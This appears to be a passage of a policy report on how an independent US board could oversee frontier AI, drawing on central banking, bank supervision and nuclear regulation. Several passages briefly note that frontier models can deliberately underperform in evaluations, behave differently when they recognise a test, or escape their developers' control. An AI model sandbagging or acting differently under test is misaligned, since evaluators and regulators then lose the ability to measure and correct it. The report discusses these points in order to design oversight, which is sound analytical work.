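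Tucker's next condition is that there is a real commitment problem. The worked example suggests there is one, but only if politicians discount the harm or cannot bring themselves to block a finished model. Another condition is that the agency's tools can be expected to work. Central bankers know roughly what a higher interest rate does, whereas an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a clean result may mean only that the testers missed something. Finally, the agency should not make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses. A board that only tested whether models could help with biological weapons could perhaps meet that condition, but the authority Poulos proposed could not, because its remit included rents and workplaces.

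Central banking does not settle whether an AI oversight body should be independent. AI oversight is more like bank regulation than like setting interest rates, and experts disagree about how much independence bank regulators need. According to Money and Banking, an economics blog, Tucker thinks agencies responsible for the resilience of the financial system may have too little protection from politics. Bernanke saw no reason to give the Fed special independence as a supervisor.

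Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, offered a simpler set of tests in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). He asked whether a decision is technical, whether its effects take a long time to appear, and whether the pain comes before the gain. Working out whether an AI model can break into a power company's network is a technical task, but deciding how much of that risk to accept is not a technical decision, even if engineers make it.

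AI safety passes Blinder's test about pain and gain more clearly than monetary policy does. Delaying a release costs money immediately, while the benefit is an avoided accident, for which nobody gets credit. It is less clear whether AI safety passes his test about time. If the worst harm from a model would arrive ten years later, politicians have a strong incentive to ignore it. If it could arrive within months, a president who waived a safety rule would still be in office to take the blame. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a weaker argument for independence based on election timing, but a stronger argument for acting quickly.

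In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) compared what motivates politicians and bureaucrats. They found bureaucrats preferable for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain whether the policymaker has that ability. Testing frontier models fits this description well, since few people can do it and a hard-working politician without the skill is of little use. For tasks that redistribute income, the result was ambiguous and depended on what instructions the bureaucrat could be given. These findings again favour making an AI board responsible for testing but not for disputes over jobs and income.

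*Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) finds that politicians who want to be re-elected will hand over some tasks, but generally not the ones it would be best for society to hand over. An AI board that Congress found easy to create would therefore deserve some suspicion, because Congress might have given it the decisions that bring only blame and kept the ones that win favours from companies.

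### Political discretion in practice: two cases from 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government intervened twice over specific frontier models, though it had no standing system for doing so. In June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

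The government stepped in because Mythos had hacking abilities that alarmed officials and business leaders. Officials privately told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Axios called what followed "improvised regulation". The administration had publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, and had earlier ordered a voluntary review system worked out with the companies.

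In these cases, a government that had promised a light touch became strict, at least in the companies' view, whereas the government in the worked example promises to be strict and then gives way. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, elected politicians acted fairly promptly, which counts against the claim that they always put growth before safety. The companies had an interest in calling the measures excessive, and an outsider cannot tell who was right without the government's test results.

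The cases do support a different argument for an independent board, that its decisions would be easier to predict. The developer in the earlier example can spend 2 on a safety measure to secure a release worth 10. If the government's decisions are partly arbitrary, the developer could be refused with the measure or approved without it. It will spend the 2 only if the measure raises the chance of release by more than 20 percentage points. An erratic government can therefore weaken safety as much as a lenient one, because companies learn that what they do makes little difference to its decisions.

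Kydland and Prescott gave a similar example. Once an inventor has made a discovery, it is efficient to refuse a patent and let everyone use it, but then inventors have less reason to invest in the next one. A government that blocks a model after its developer has met every published standard makes the same mistake. The administration seems to have recognized the problem. According to Claims Journal, the plan that Bessent helped develop would give companies more certainty. It was also meant to please Wall Street firms that wanted less risk of AI-assisted hacking, the sort of ally that an independent body needs under Posen's theory.

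A department under the president's control could also be predictable if it published standards and applied them consistently. Independence helps only if the president would be tempted to depart from those standards for some companies. A second dispute shows how that temptation could arise.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a report by The Next Web. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

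That argument has some force, because an army that depends on software has good reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves or disagrees with how the army means to use it. But in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

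An AI board would probably not have prevented this dispute over military purchasing, since none of the proposals would let a board tell the Pentagon whom to buy from. The dispute is still relevant because the government is a large customer of the companies it would regulate. If the same administration also decided which models could go on sale, it could delay a company's release to win a contract dispute, or approve a dangerous model from a company that had conceded. Nobody has shown that either happened in 2026, but the possibility is a reasonable argument for having separate bodies make purchasing and release decisions.

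### Are these choices too political to delegate?

Critics can accept all of this and still say that elected officials should make the decisions. Katz and Miran (2024) make this argument about the Fed in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*. They think that insulation from politics helps monetary policy, but that the Fed has come to make choices that are political by nature. In a crisis, its officials decide who gets credit and on what terms, such as whether bonds backed by student loans deserve better treatment than bonds backed by used cars. Katz and Miran would put bank supervision and crisis lending under officials who answer to the president.

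Their reasoning applies fairly strongly to AI. An interest rate affects every borrower, whereas a decision about a model affects one named company. A two-month delay could send that company's customers to a rival, so an AI board would be choosing winners even if it did not intend to. It would also have to weigh different kinds of good against each other. Letting the public download a powerful model may help thousands of researchers but also slightly raise the chance of a serious attack. Experts can estimate parts of that tradeoff, with wide margins of error, but their expertise cannot determine how much benefit to research would justify the added risk.

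National security makes the objection stronger. Some of the evidence about a model's dangers will be secret, and the president is responsible for defending the country against attacks that use the model. The right decision may also depend on what other countries are doing. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks, a former White House official who still advised President Trump, called it "concerning". He blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands that the government approve models. Sacks may be wrong about the cause, but an AI board of computer scientists would be badly placed to judge how much risk to accept at home to stay ahead of China.

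These objections are strongest against giving an independent body the final decision to release or block a model, and much weaker against giving independence to the people who test what the model can do. Whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a question of fact, and a president has no legitimate reason to influence the answer. If a board tested models and published what it safely could, elected officials could still choose to accept a risk, but they could no longer deny that it existed.

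Central-bank theory has a version of this compromise. Debelle and Fischer describe work by Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule its conservative central banker but suffers a penalty for doing so. The banker then behaves conservatively in ordinary times and responds more strongly to large shocks, so that the government never has to use the power. For AI, the penalty might be having to state publicly that the president was releasing a model against the board's advice. A president would probably accept that in a war, but might hesitate to do it just so a company could meet its release date.

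## What would the body be told to achieve?

Independence is easier to accept in a central bank because everyone can see when the bank is failing, even without access to its files. American consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, while the Fed was aiming for about 2 percent on a similar index.

Several features of an inflation target make this possible. Government statisticians outside the central bank collect the price data and publish a new inflation figure every month, so a small miss shows up before a large one. The bank's interest rate affects inflation, though slowly, so it is fair to hold the bank responsible for it. Inflation that is too low also misses the target, so a central bank cannot succeed just by being as strict as possible.

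In Britain, elected politicians set the inflation target. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank must keep prices stable and, subject to that, support the government's policies for growth and employment. The Treasury states at least once a year what price stability means, and the Bank sets interest rates to achieve it. In December 2003 the government switched the target to a different price index, but the Bank's job stayed the same. The Fed has more freedom because Congress told it to pursue stable prices without giving a number, and the Fed itself announced in 2012 that this meant 2 percent inflation.

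An AI board has no obvious equivalent. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of "AI safety": making systems pursue the goals their makers intended, testing for dangerous capabilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI. A board told only to "ensure AI safety" would have to choose among these, and so would gain goal independence by accident. Politicians could also reinterpret the phrase. Wallsten recounts that in June 2025 the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary described its earlier mission as "censorship".

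### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

Some dangerous industries already work to a numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturers sets the limit, and failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

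Suppose Congress told an AI board to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from frontier models below 1 in 10,000. Experience could not show whether the board was succeeding. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p was below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Engineers cannot observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate in a new aircraft either, but they can calculate it from the failure rates of parts they have tested. AI models can't be divided into parts whose failure rates can be measured and combined this way. Researchers have begun to adapt the nuclear industry's methods to AI, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the work as nascent.

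That leaves expert opinion, which varies enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. A panel can narrow the range. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing one within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

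A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, or 200 times the limit in the example. The board would have missed its target from the first day unless it used a more optimistic panel. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the wording of the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

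Companies would try to influence who sat on the panel, and they could also exploit the choice of baseline. AI developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 5 percent riskier than the last, twenty releases in a row could pass and raise the risk to more than two and a half times its original level.

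Congress would also have to state publicly how much risk it would accept. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people works out to an average of 100 deaths a year. At 1 percent, the average is 10,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Elected politicians should make that choice. Developers have mostly avoided making it too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), almost all of them score below 10 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and none states it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't make clear what probability of such harm would be acceptable.

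The wording of such a ceiling would last for decades, but the estimate behind it would need redoing with every important release. An AI board could usefully publish the estimate, but the estimate would be a poor way to judge whether the board had done its job.

### Limits on named capabilities

A mandate could instead name what frontier models must not enable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four things: biological weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape their developers' control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. The proposed rules would cover Anthropic itself. They would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development.

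Hacking is probably the easiest of the four to measure, because testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether the model breaks in. For biological weapons, testers can't let anyone make a weapon, so they measure steps towards making one. Realistic trials need many qualified volunteers, and Ziosi and colleagues note that such trials are slow and costly and can create security risks. Much of the evidence on automated research is in the developer's own records. Loss of control is the hardest to measure, because there are no past cases to learn from and because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform in evaluations.

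Even if a model doesn't deliberately underperform, a company could get a low score by giving testers less computing power per question than customers will have, fewer attempts, or worse software tools. It could also stop training just below the compute threshold.

Combining several measures into one index would not remove these incentives. Mehta proposes three scores based on banking rules. One multiplies a model's training compute by ratings from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and reach. Another counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours with limited access, so 1,000 hours through the public interface might count as 200. A third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta admits that companies would game the scores, as banks did when they used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. Bank regulators responded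 by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula.

Another problem with the first score is that it rates autonomy against the most autonomous system so far, so the leading model always scores 1. If every company's models became much more autonomous over a year, this part of the score would not change.

Capability tests also go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026 a model had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, lasted about eight months. Frontier models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched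 it in March 2026. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So no frontier model would have exceeded a limit of 80 percent on this test in March, and in November Astra would have been over or under it depending on the set-up.

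A legal limit would become outdated just as these two benchmarks did, with worse consequences, although neither benchmark measures danger. Once every leading model exceeds the limit, the board must either ban them all or abandon the limit. A limit on hacking ability would already have reached this point. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A rule written a few years ago against models that could do this would now keep them from the people who fix such flaws.

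Limiting what people can get out of a model once its safeguards are in place may work better. A team outside the board could regularly try to extract forbidden help from every frontier model on the market and publish how many expert hours it took. This measure is an illustration, not a published proposal, but it has some of the virtues of an inflation rate. The board wouldn't produce it, it would come out regularly, and a newspaper reader would easily notice a fall from 400 hours to 40. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit at which it would stop being informative. Companies would still patch the attacks they had seen and leave others open, so the team would have to keep changing its methods. The measure would also reveal little about loss of control, and it would be close to zero for many models that anyone can download and modify.

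### Counting incidents

The monthly number of AI incidents looks most like an inflation figure, and it measures actual harm rather than a model's ability to cause it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor already collect incidents publicly, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that reporting to them is voluntary and that the two are incompatible. A law could make reporting compulsory, as it is for serious aviation accidents.

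Companies would then have a reason to avoid looking for incidents, or to classify the ones they found as user error. A developer with good monitoring would report more incidents than a careless one and so look more dangerous. The total would also rise as more people used AI, even if each use became safer, so the board would need a rate. It is not clear what the denominator should be, because a ten-second conversation and an agent that works unsupervised for a week are not comparable units.

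The worst harms are also too rare to show up in a count. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a series of small equipment failures. A count of radiation injuries up to that month would have given no warning, though records of minor faults might have if somebody had known which ones mattered. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, paid much more attention to small failures that could lead to severe accidents, according to its account *Our History*.

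Incident counts would become outdated more slowly than capability tests, because a death or a stolen model means the same thing every year. But they describe models that companies have already released. The board could use them to check whether its other measures predict incidents. Making them its only target would be dangerous, because the board could reach zero incidents by blocking every model.

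### Did a safety-only mandate stop nuclear power?

People who worry about an overcautious AI regulator often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From 1954, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a dual mandate to encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics in the 1960s said its rules were too weak, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which began operating in January 1975.

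President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the case against the NRC. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order argues that this happened because the agency tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" and ignored the downsides of doing so.

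Other evidence does not fit the explanation well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), companies had announced up to 30 new reactors by late 2008, and most of the projects stalled when natural gas became cheaper and limits on carbon emissions looked less certain. Licences that the NRC issued for six reactors between 2015 and 2017 are still valid, but nobody has announced plans to build the reactors. If the regulator had been the main obstacle, companies would presumably have used these licences. Two projects that did start, in Georgia and South Carolina, ran far over budget, and the owners cancelled the South Carolina project in 2017.

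A moderate version of the critics' claim could well be true. The NRC did not simply refuse to allow new plants, but it may have made them more expensive by demanding costly designs or taking a long time over reviews that it billed by the hour. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, estimates that power from a new nuclear plant would cost 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.7 cents from gas. That comparison does not show how much of the nuclear cost comes from regulation.

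The NRC's mandate was probably never about safety alone. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes the old mission statement, which promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". "Adequate" leaves room for judgement about cost. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, argues in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* that the NRC had the authority to consider benefits from the start but failed to use it. The NRC contended that it had no such authority. If the Breakthrough Institute is right, the habits of the NRC's officials mattered more than the wording Congress gave them, and changing that wording might have little effect.

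In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. The provision, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reproduces, also kept the duty of adequate protection. In January 2025 the NRC approved a new statement that describes protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). Trump's executive order went further, telling the agency to weigh economic and national security benefits, to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

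The first major reactor rule under the order came in October 2026. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants may now use test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still show that their own design meets every requirement. This is a sensible change that saves work while keeping the standards largely intact. It is too early to know whether more plants will be built as a result, and the NRC was already issuing permits for small test reactors in 2023, before Congress acted.

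### Safety and benefit together

The NRC's critics are right that a safety-only mandate leaves out the benefits lost when a regulator discourages a technology. A reactor accident is an obvious failure, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for the plants a regulator discouraged or the pollution from the coal burned instead. A dual mandate of safety and benefit would be meant to correct this. For AI, the benefits would include things such as medical research that a delayed model might have sped up.

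Sunstein suggests that the rules of his AI commission might generally have to consider costs and benefits, "specified and spelled out in a sentence or two". A cost-benefit test would be hard to apply because the result can depend on small differences in risk. Suppose releasing a model is worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The release passes the test if it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Experts who disagree by tens of percentage points about the overall danger are unlikely to agree on whether one model adds 0.1 or 0.3 points. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to problems with such high stakes and uncertainty.

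Companies would supply most of the estimates of benefit, and if a product were never released, nobody could check those estimates against its sales. A dual mandate would hardly ever go out of date, mainly because it would rule out so little. A board could defend almost any decision by giving more weight to one of the two goals.

Ranking the body's goals would help. The Fed's mandate lets it decide how to balance employment and prices, whereas the Bank of England may support growth only once it has dealt with inflation. An AI board with a British-style mandate would have to choose the fastest and cheapest way of meeting a fixed standard of protection. The government would set and publish the standard, and revise it every year.

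### How wide should the remit be?

Most of the measures above concern a few extreme dangers from frontier models. AI also affects jobs, discrimination and competition between companies, and a board could be responsible for those too, as in Poulos's plan. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned put two wider problems, the concentration of power and false information, among the five most severe risks. They also saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

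This is a good reason for the government to act on those risks, but a weak one for giving them all to the same body. If fewer models helped with cyberattacks while unemployment rose, nobody could say whether the board had succeeded, especially since a board that tests models has little influence over unemployment. Other agencies already handle discrimination and monopolies, and they can apply existing law to companies that use AI. Anthropic would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. That suits a company that would rather not answer to a powerful general regulator, but it also fits Tucker's argument that an independent body should not decide who gains and who loses.

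Competition is harder to separate from safety. Mehta warns that expensive safety rules can protect large companies, because only they can afford to comply. A board that ignored this might create a small cartel of approved developers. The board could have a duty to report on how its rules affect smaller companies, while the competition authorities kept the power to act.

Even a narrow remit has to cover the right models. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt a small developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and Wallsten notes that Chinese start-ups have attracted attention for capable work at low reported cost. The remit should also cover models that companies use internally, which are often their most advanced and which Mehta counts among the least regulated.

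### A sample clause

The following mandate is an illustration, not taken from any proposal. It combines a short list of harms to prevent, a lower-priority second goal, and a standard set by elected politicians.

A statute could require the board to prevent frontier models, whether released or in internal use, from substantially helping anyone seeking to cause catastrophic harm, and from causing such harm outside their developers' control. Catastrophic harm would mean more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. This duty would take priority over a second one, to avoid unnecessary delay to the development and use of AI. The board would publish the tests by which it judges success and review them every six months, and a separate body would run the tests and publish the results. Each year the President would publish the level of protection, measured by those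 tests, that the board must secure.

Lawyers would first dispute the meaning of "substantial help". A model may help far more than a search engine but hardly more than a rival's model that anyone can download. The company would argue for the second comparison. If the board accepted it, once the least careful developer had released a dangerous model, every other developer could release one that was just as dangerous.

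The phrase "outside their developers' control" is no clearer. It clearly covers a model that copies itself to another company's computers. It may not cover an AI agent that misunderstands an instruction and shuts down a hospital's records system, because the developer could have stopped the agent at any time but did not know it needed to.

The definition of catastrophe in subsection (5) implicitly values a life at $10 million. Its figures match those xAI uses for misuse, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The thresholds Saeri and colleagues used, a million deaths or $100 billion, imply a value of $100,000. A $1 billion threshold would also include some serious but ordinary software failures. Because the clause requires a single event, a million small frauds would not count, whatever their total cost.

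Companies would rely on the phrase "unnecessary delay", which resembles the wording Congress gave the NRC. They could use it to challenge each extra month of testing, and the board would have to show that the month was necessary before it knew what the tests would find.

Subsection (4) would probably cause the biggest political fight. If the test was how long an expert team needed to get forbidden help from a model, one president might require 500 hours and the next only five. The board would then meet its target while doing very little, much as the Fed did when it held interest rates down for the Treasury in the 1940s. Sudden changes would be less likely if Congress set the level, but Congress might leave the same number in place for ten years while models and attackers improved.

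## What powers would it need, and how would it use them?

The Fed can change the price of borrowing across the economy without ordering anyone to do anything. Banks keep money, called reserves, in accounts at the Fed, which chooses the interest rate it pays on them. If it pays 4 percent, a bank has little reason to lend its reserves to another bank for much less. The Fed also buys and sells government bonds, paying with new reserves when it buys, to keep enough reserves in the system for its rate to hold. The closest counterpart for AI would be computing power, which developers buy or rent from private companies. To steer its price, a board would have to own a large share of the world's AI chips, and a higher price would affect a hospital analysing scans as much as the developer of a dangerous model. The developer might pay it anyway if it expected to earn billions. An AI board would therefore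 have to rely on orders, and it could only give good ones if it knew what the companies were doing.

### Seeing the models

On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Fed, called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic had kept the model off the market and given it to about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, to repair their own systems. The Fed was not among them, and according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), it went without access for at least three months after the meeting, while Anthropic added more than 150 organisations to the scheme.

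Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. He had raised the matter with authorities across the government, so Anthropic was apparently not the only one with a say. Other agencies knew more, since Anthropic had been in talks with the government's cybersecurity agency and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Fed had warned the banks about the model but could not use it to check its own systems. Its independence and its examiners inside the banks did not help, because neither gives it a right to see an AI company's model.

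The April meeting also produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The article proposes that regulators define in advance what justifies such a warning and who must attend, then send each institution a confidential written summary. Each institution would have to document its response. An AI board would issue warnings often, and without a procedure like this, nobody could tell later whether anyone had acted on them.

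METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had a different problem at Anthropic. It was given access but could not publish much of what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

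METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this because it had secured the right to say when redactions mattered. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

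Anthropic's August report shows why a regulator should not rely on the published versions of such reports. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public text said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private text gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was not exactly false, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

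Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR found that, apart from the exceptions it listed, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But all four had volunteered, and a company with something to hide could have declined to take part.

An AI board would need the legal right to test any frontier model, including those used only internally, to read the developer's records, and to interview its staff in private. The board, not the company, should decide what to redact before publication. It would have to redact a lot, because readers could use evidence about how to speed up AI research to speed up their own. Outside reviewers with security clearance could check the full version.

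Collecting so much information also creates a risk of abuse. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand secret access to their models or punish firms that had fallen out of favour. He would have the law restrict what officials may do with the data, keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and users' data out of the reports, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it. These limits would help most if they were in place before reporting began.

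### Examiners inside the companies

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), in a *Wall Street Journal* commentary, proposed bank supervision as the model for overseeing frontier developers. According to *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post that quotes them, they argued that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval". The blogger replies that officials leak information, that Chinese spies have often got into government systems, and that examiners stationed in banks did not prevent the bank failures of 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position closer to Conti-Brown and Werbach's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily.

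Regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so they use substitutes such as the amount of capital it holds, and banks adapt to the substitutes. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, describes an early rule that required banks to hold capital against promises to lend for more than one year, but not against shorter promises. Banks began to write a large share of their promises for just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed did. An examiner at an AI company might similarly notice that the company was testing a model with a weaker set of tools than its customers would get.

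Fed examiners also supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history. The examiners had spotted the risks but acted slowly. Lenient leadership cannot fully explain the delay. Tarullo, a former Fed governor, notes that supervisors fell short for several years at this bank and at two others that failed that spring, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

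His own explanation is that senior officials cannot easily see whether an examiner is doing good work, so they issue detailed instructions, which discourage the judgement that makes examiners useful. Congress has also never said how safe a bank should be, so examiners have no clear standard to enforce. An AI examiner would often be in a worse position. They might suspect that a model behaves better when it recognises a test but have little proof, and a committee could keep asking for more evidence as the release date approached. One remedy would be to give the company ten days to answer any concern an examiner put in writing, and to require a board vote before anyone could close the matter. That would produce some false alarms, and busy examiners might learn to write fewer concerns.

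An AI board would also need penalties short of banning a model. For decades the federal Comptroller of the Currency could do little about a badly run national bank except close it, and so often let breaches pass. In 1966 Congress gave bank regulators the power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. An AI board that could only ban a model would have the same problem the Comptroller once had, especially if the model earned billions of dollars and hospitals relied on it. Anthropic proposes fines that would be tied to a developer's worldwide revenue and would increase with repeated violations.

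### Approving or blocking a release

The most direct power is to bar companies from selling a frontier model without the board's approval. The board would need a published standard, enough testers, and a deadline for each decision, with a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline. If the model were approved automatically, a company could run out the clock by swamping the testers with documents, but automatic refusal would mean that an understaffed board blocked models it had not had time to review.

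Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that the board's tests catch eight of them but also wrongly flag one in ten safe models. These figures are invented and probably overstate the tests' accuracy. The board would flag 27 models, of which 19 were safe, and clear 173, of which two were dangerous. If it blocked every model it flagged, about 70 percent of the blocked models would be safe, and the companies behind them would give critics evidence against the board. A flag should therefore lead to closer testing, and the board should refuse a model only after that.

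It is also hard to define what an approval covers. Developers alter models after release, connect them to new tools and let them use more computing power on each answer, and any of these changes can add a dangerous ability. Approving only one exact version at a time would bring the board more applications than it could handle, while approving a whole family of models might leave a dangerous version untested. The rule could require a new application whenever a change raised the score on a dangerous-capability test by more than a set amount, but it would then depend on the developer to run that test.

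### Compute thresholds and the pace of training

A compute threshold needs less judgement. Developers would report large training runs, and the board would check the reports against the records of the companies that own the data centres. As with the one-year lending promises, some developers would stop just short of the line. Dangerous models would also fall below the threshold as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about an eighth of that in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss it. Lowering the threshold every year would keep such models covered, but it would also bring in more and more small developers and university laboratories. A threshold can help the board decide whom to examine, but it cannot set the pace of AI development.

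To set the pace of AI development, the board would have to control when companies train models or how much computing power the training uses. Amodei's principles for legislation include "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from improving AI without people, and a broader duty to control the pace of frontier development. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

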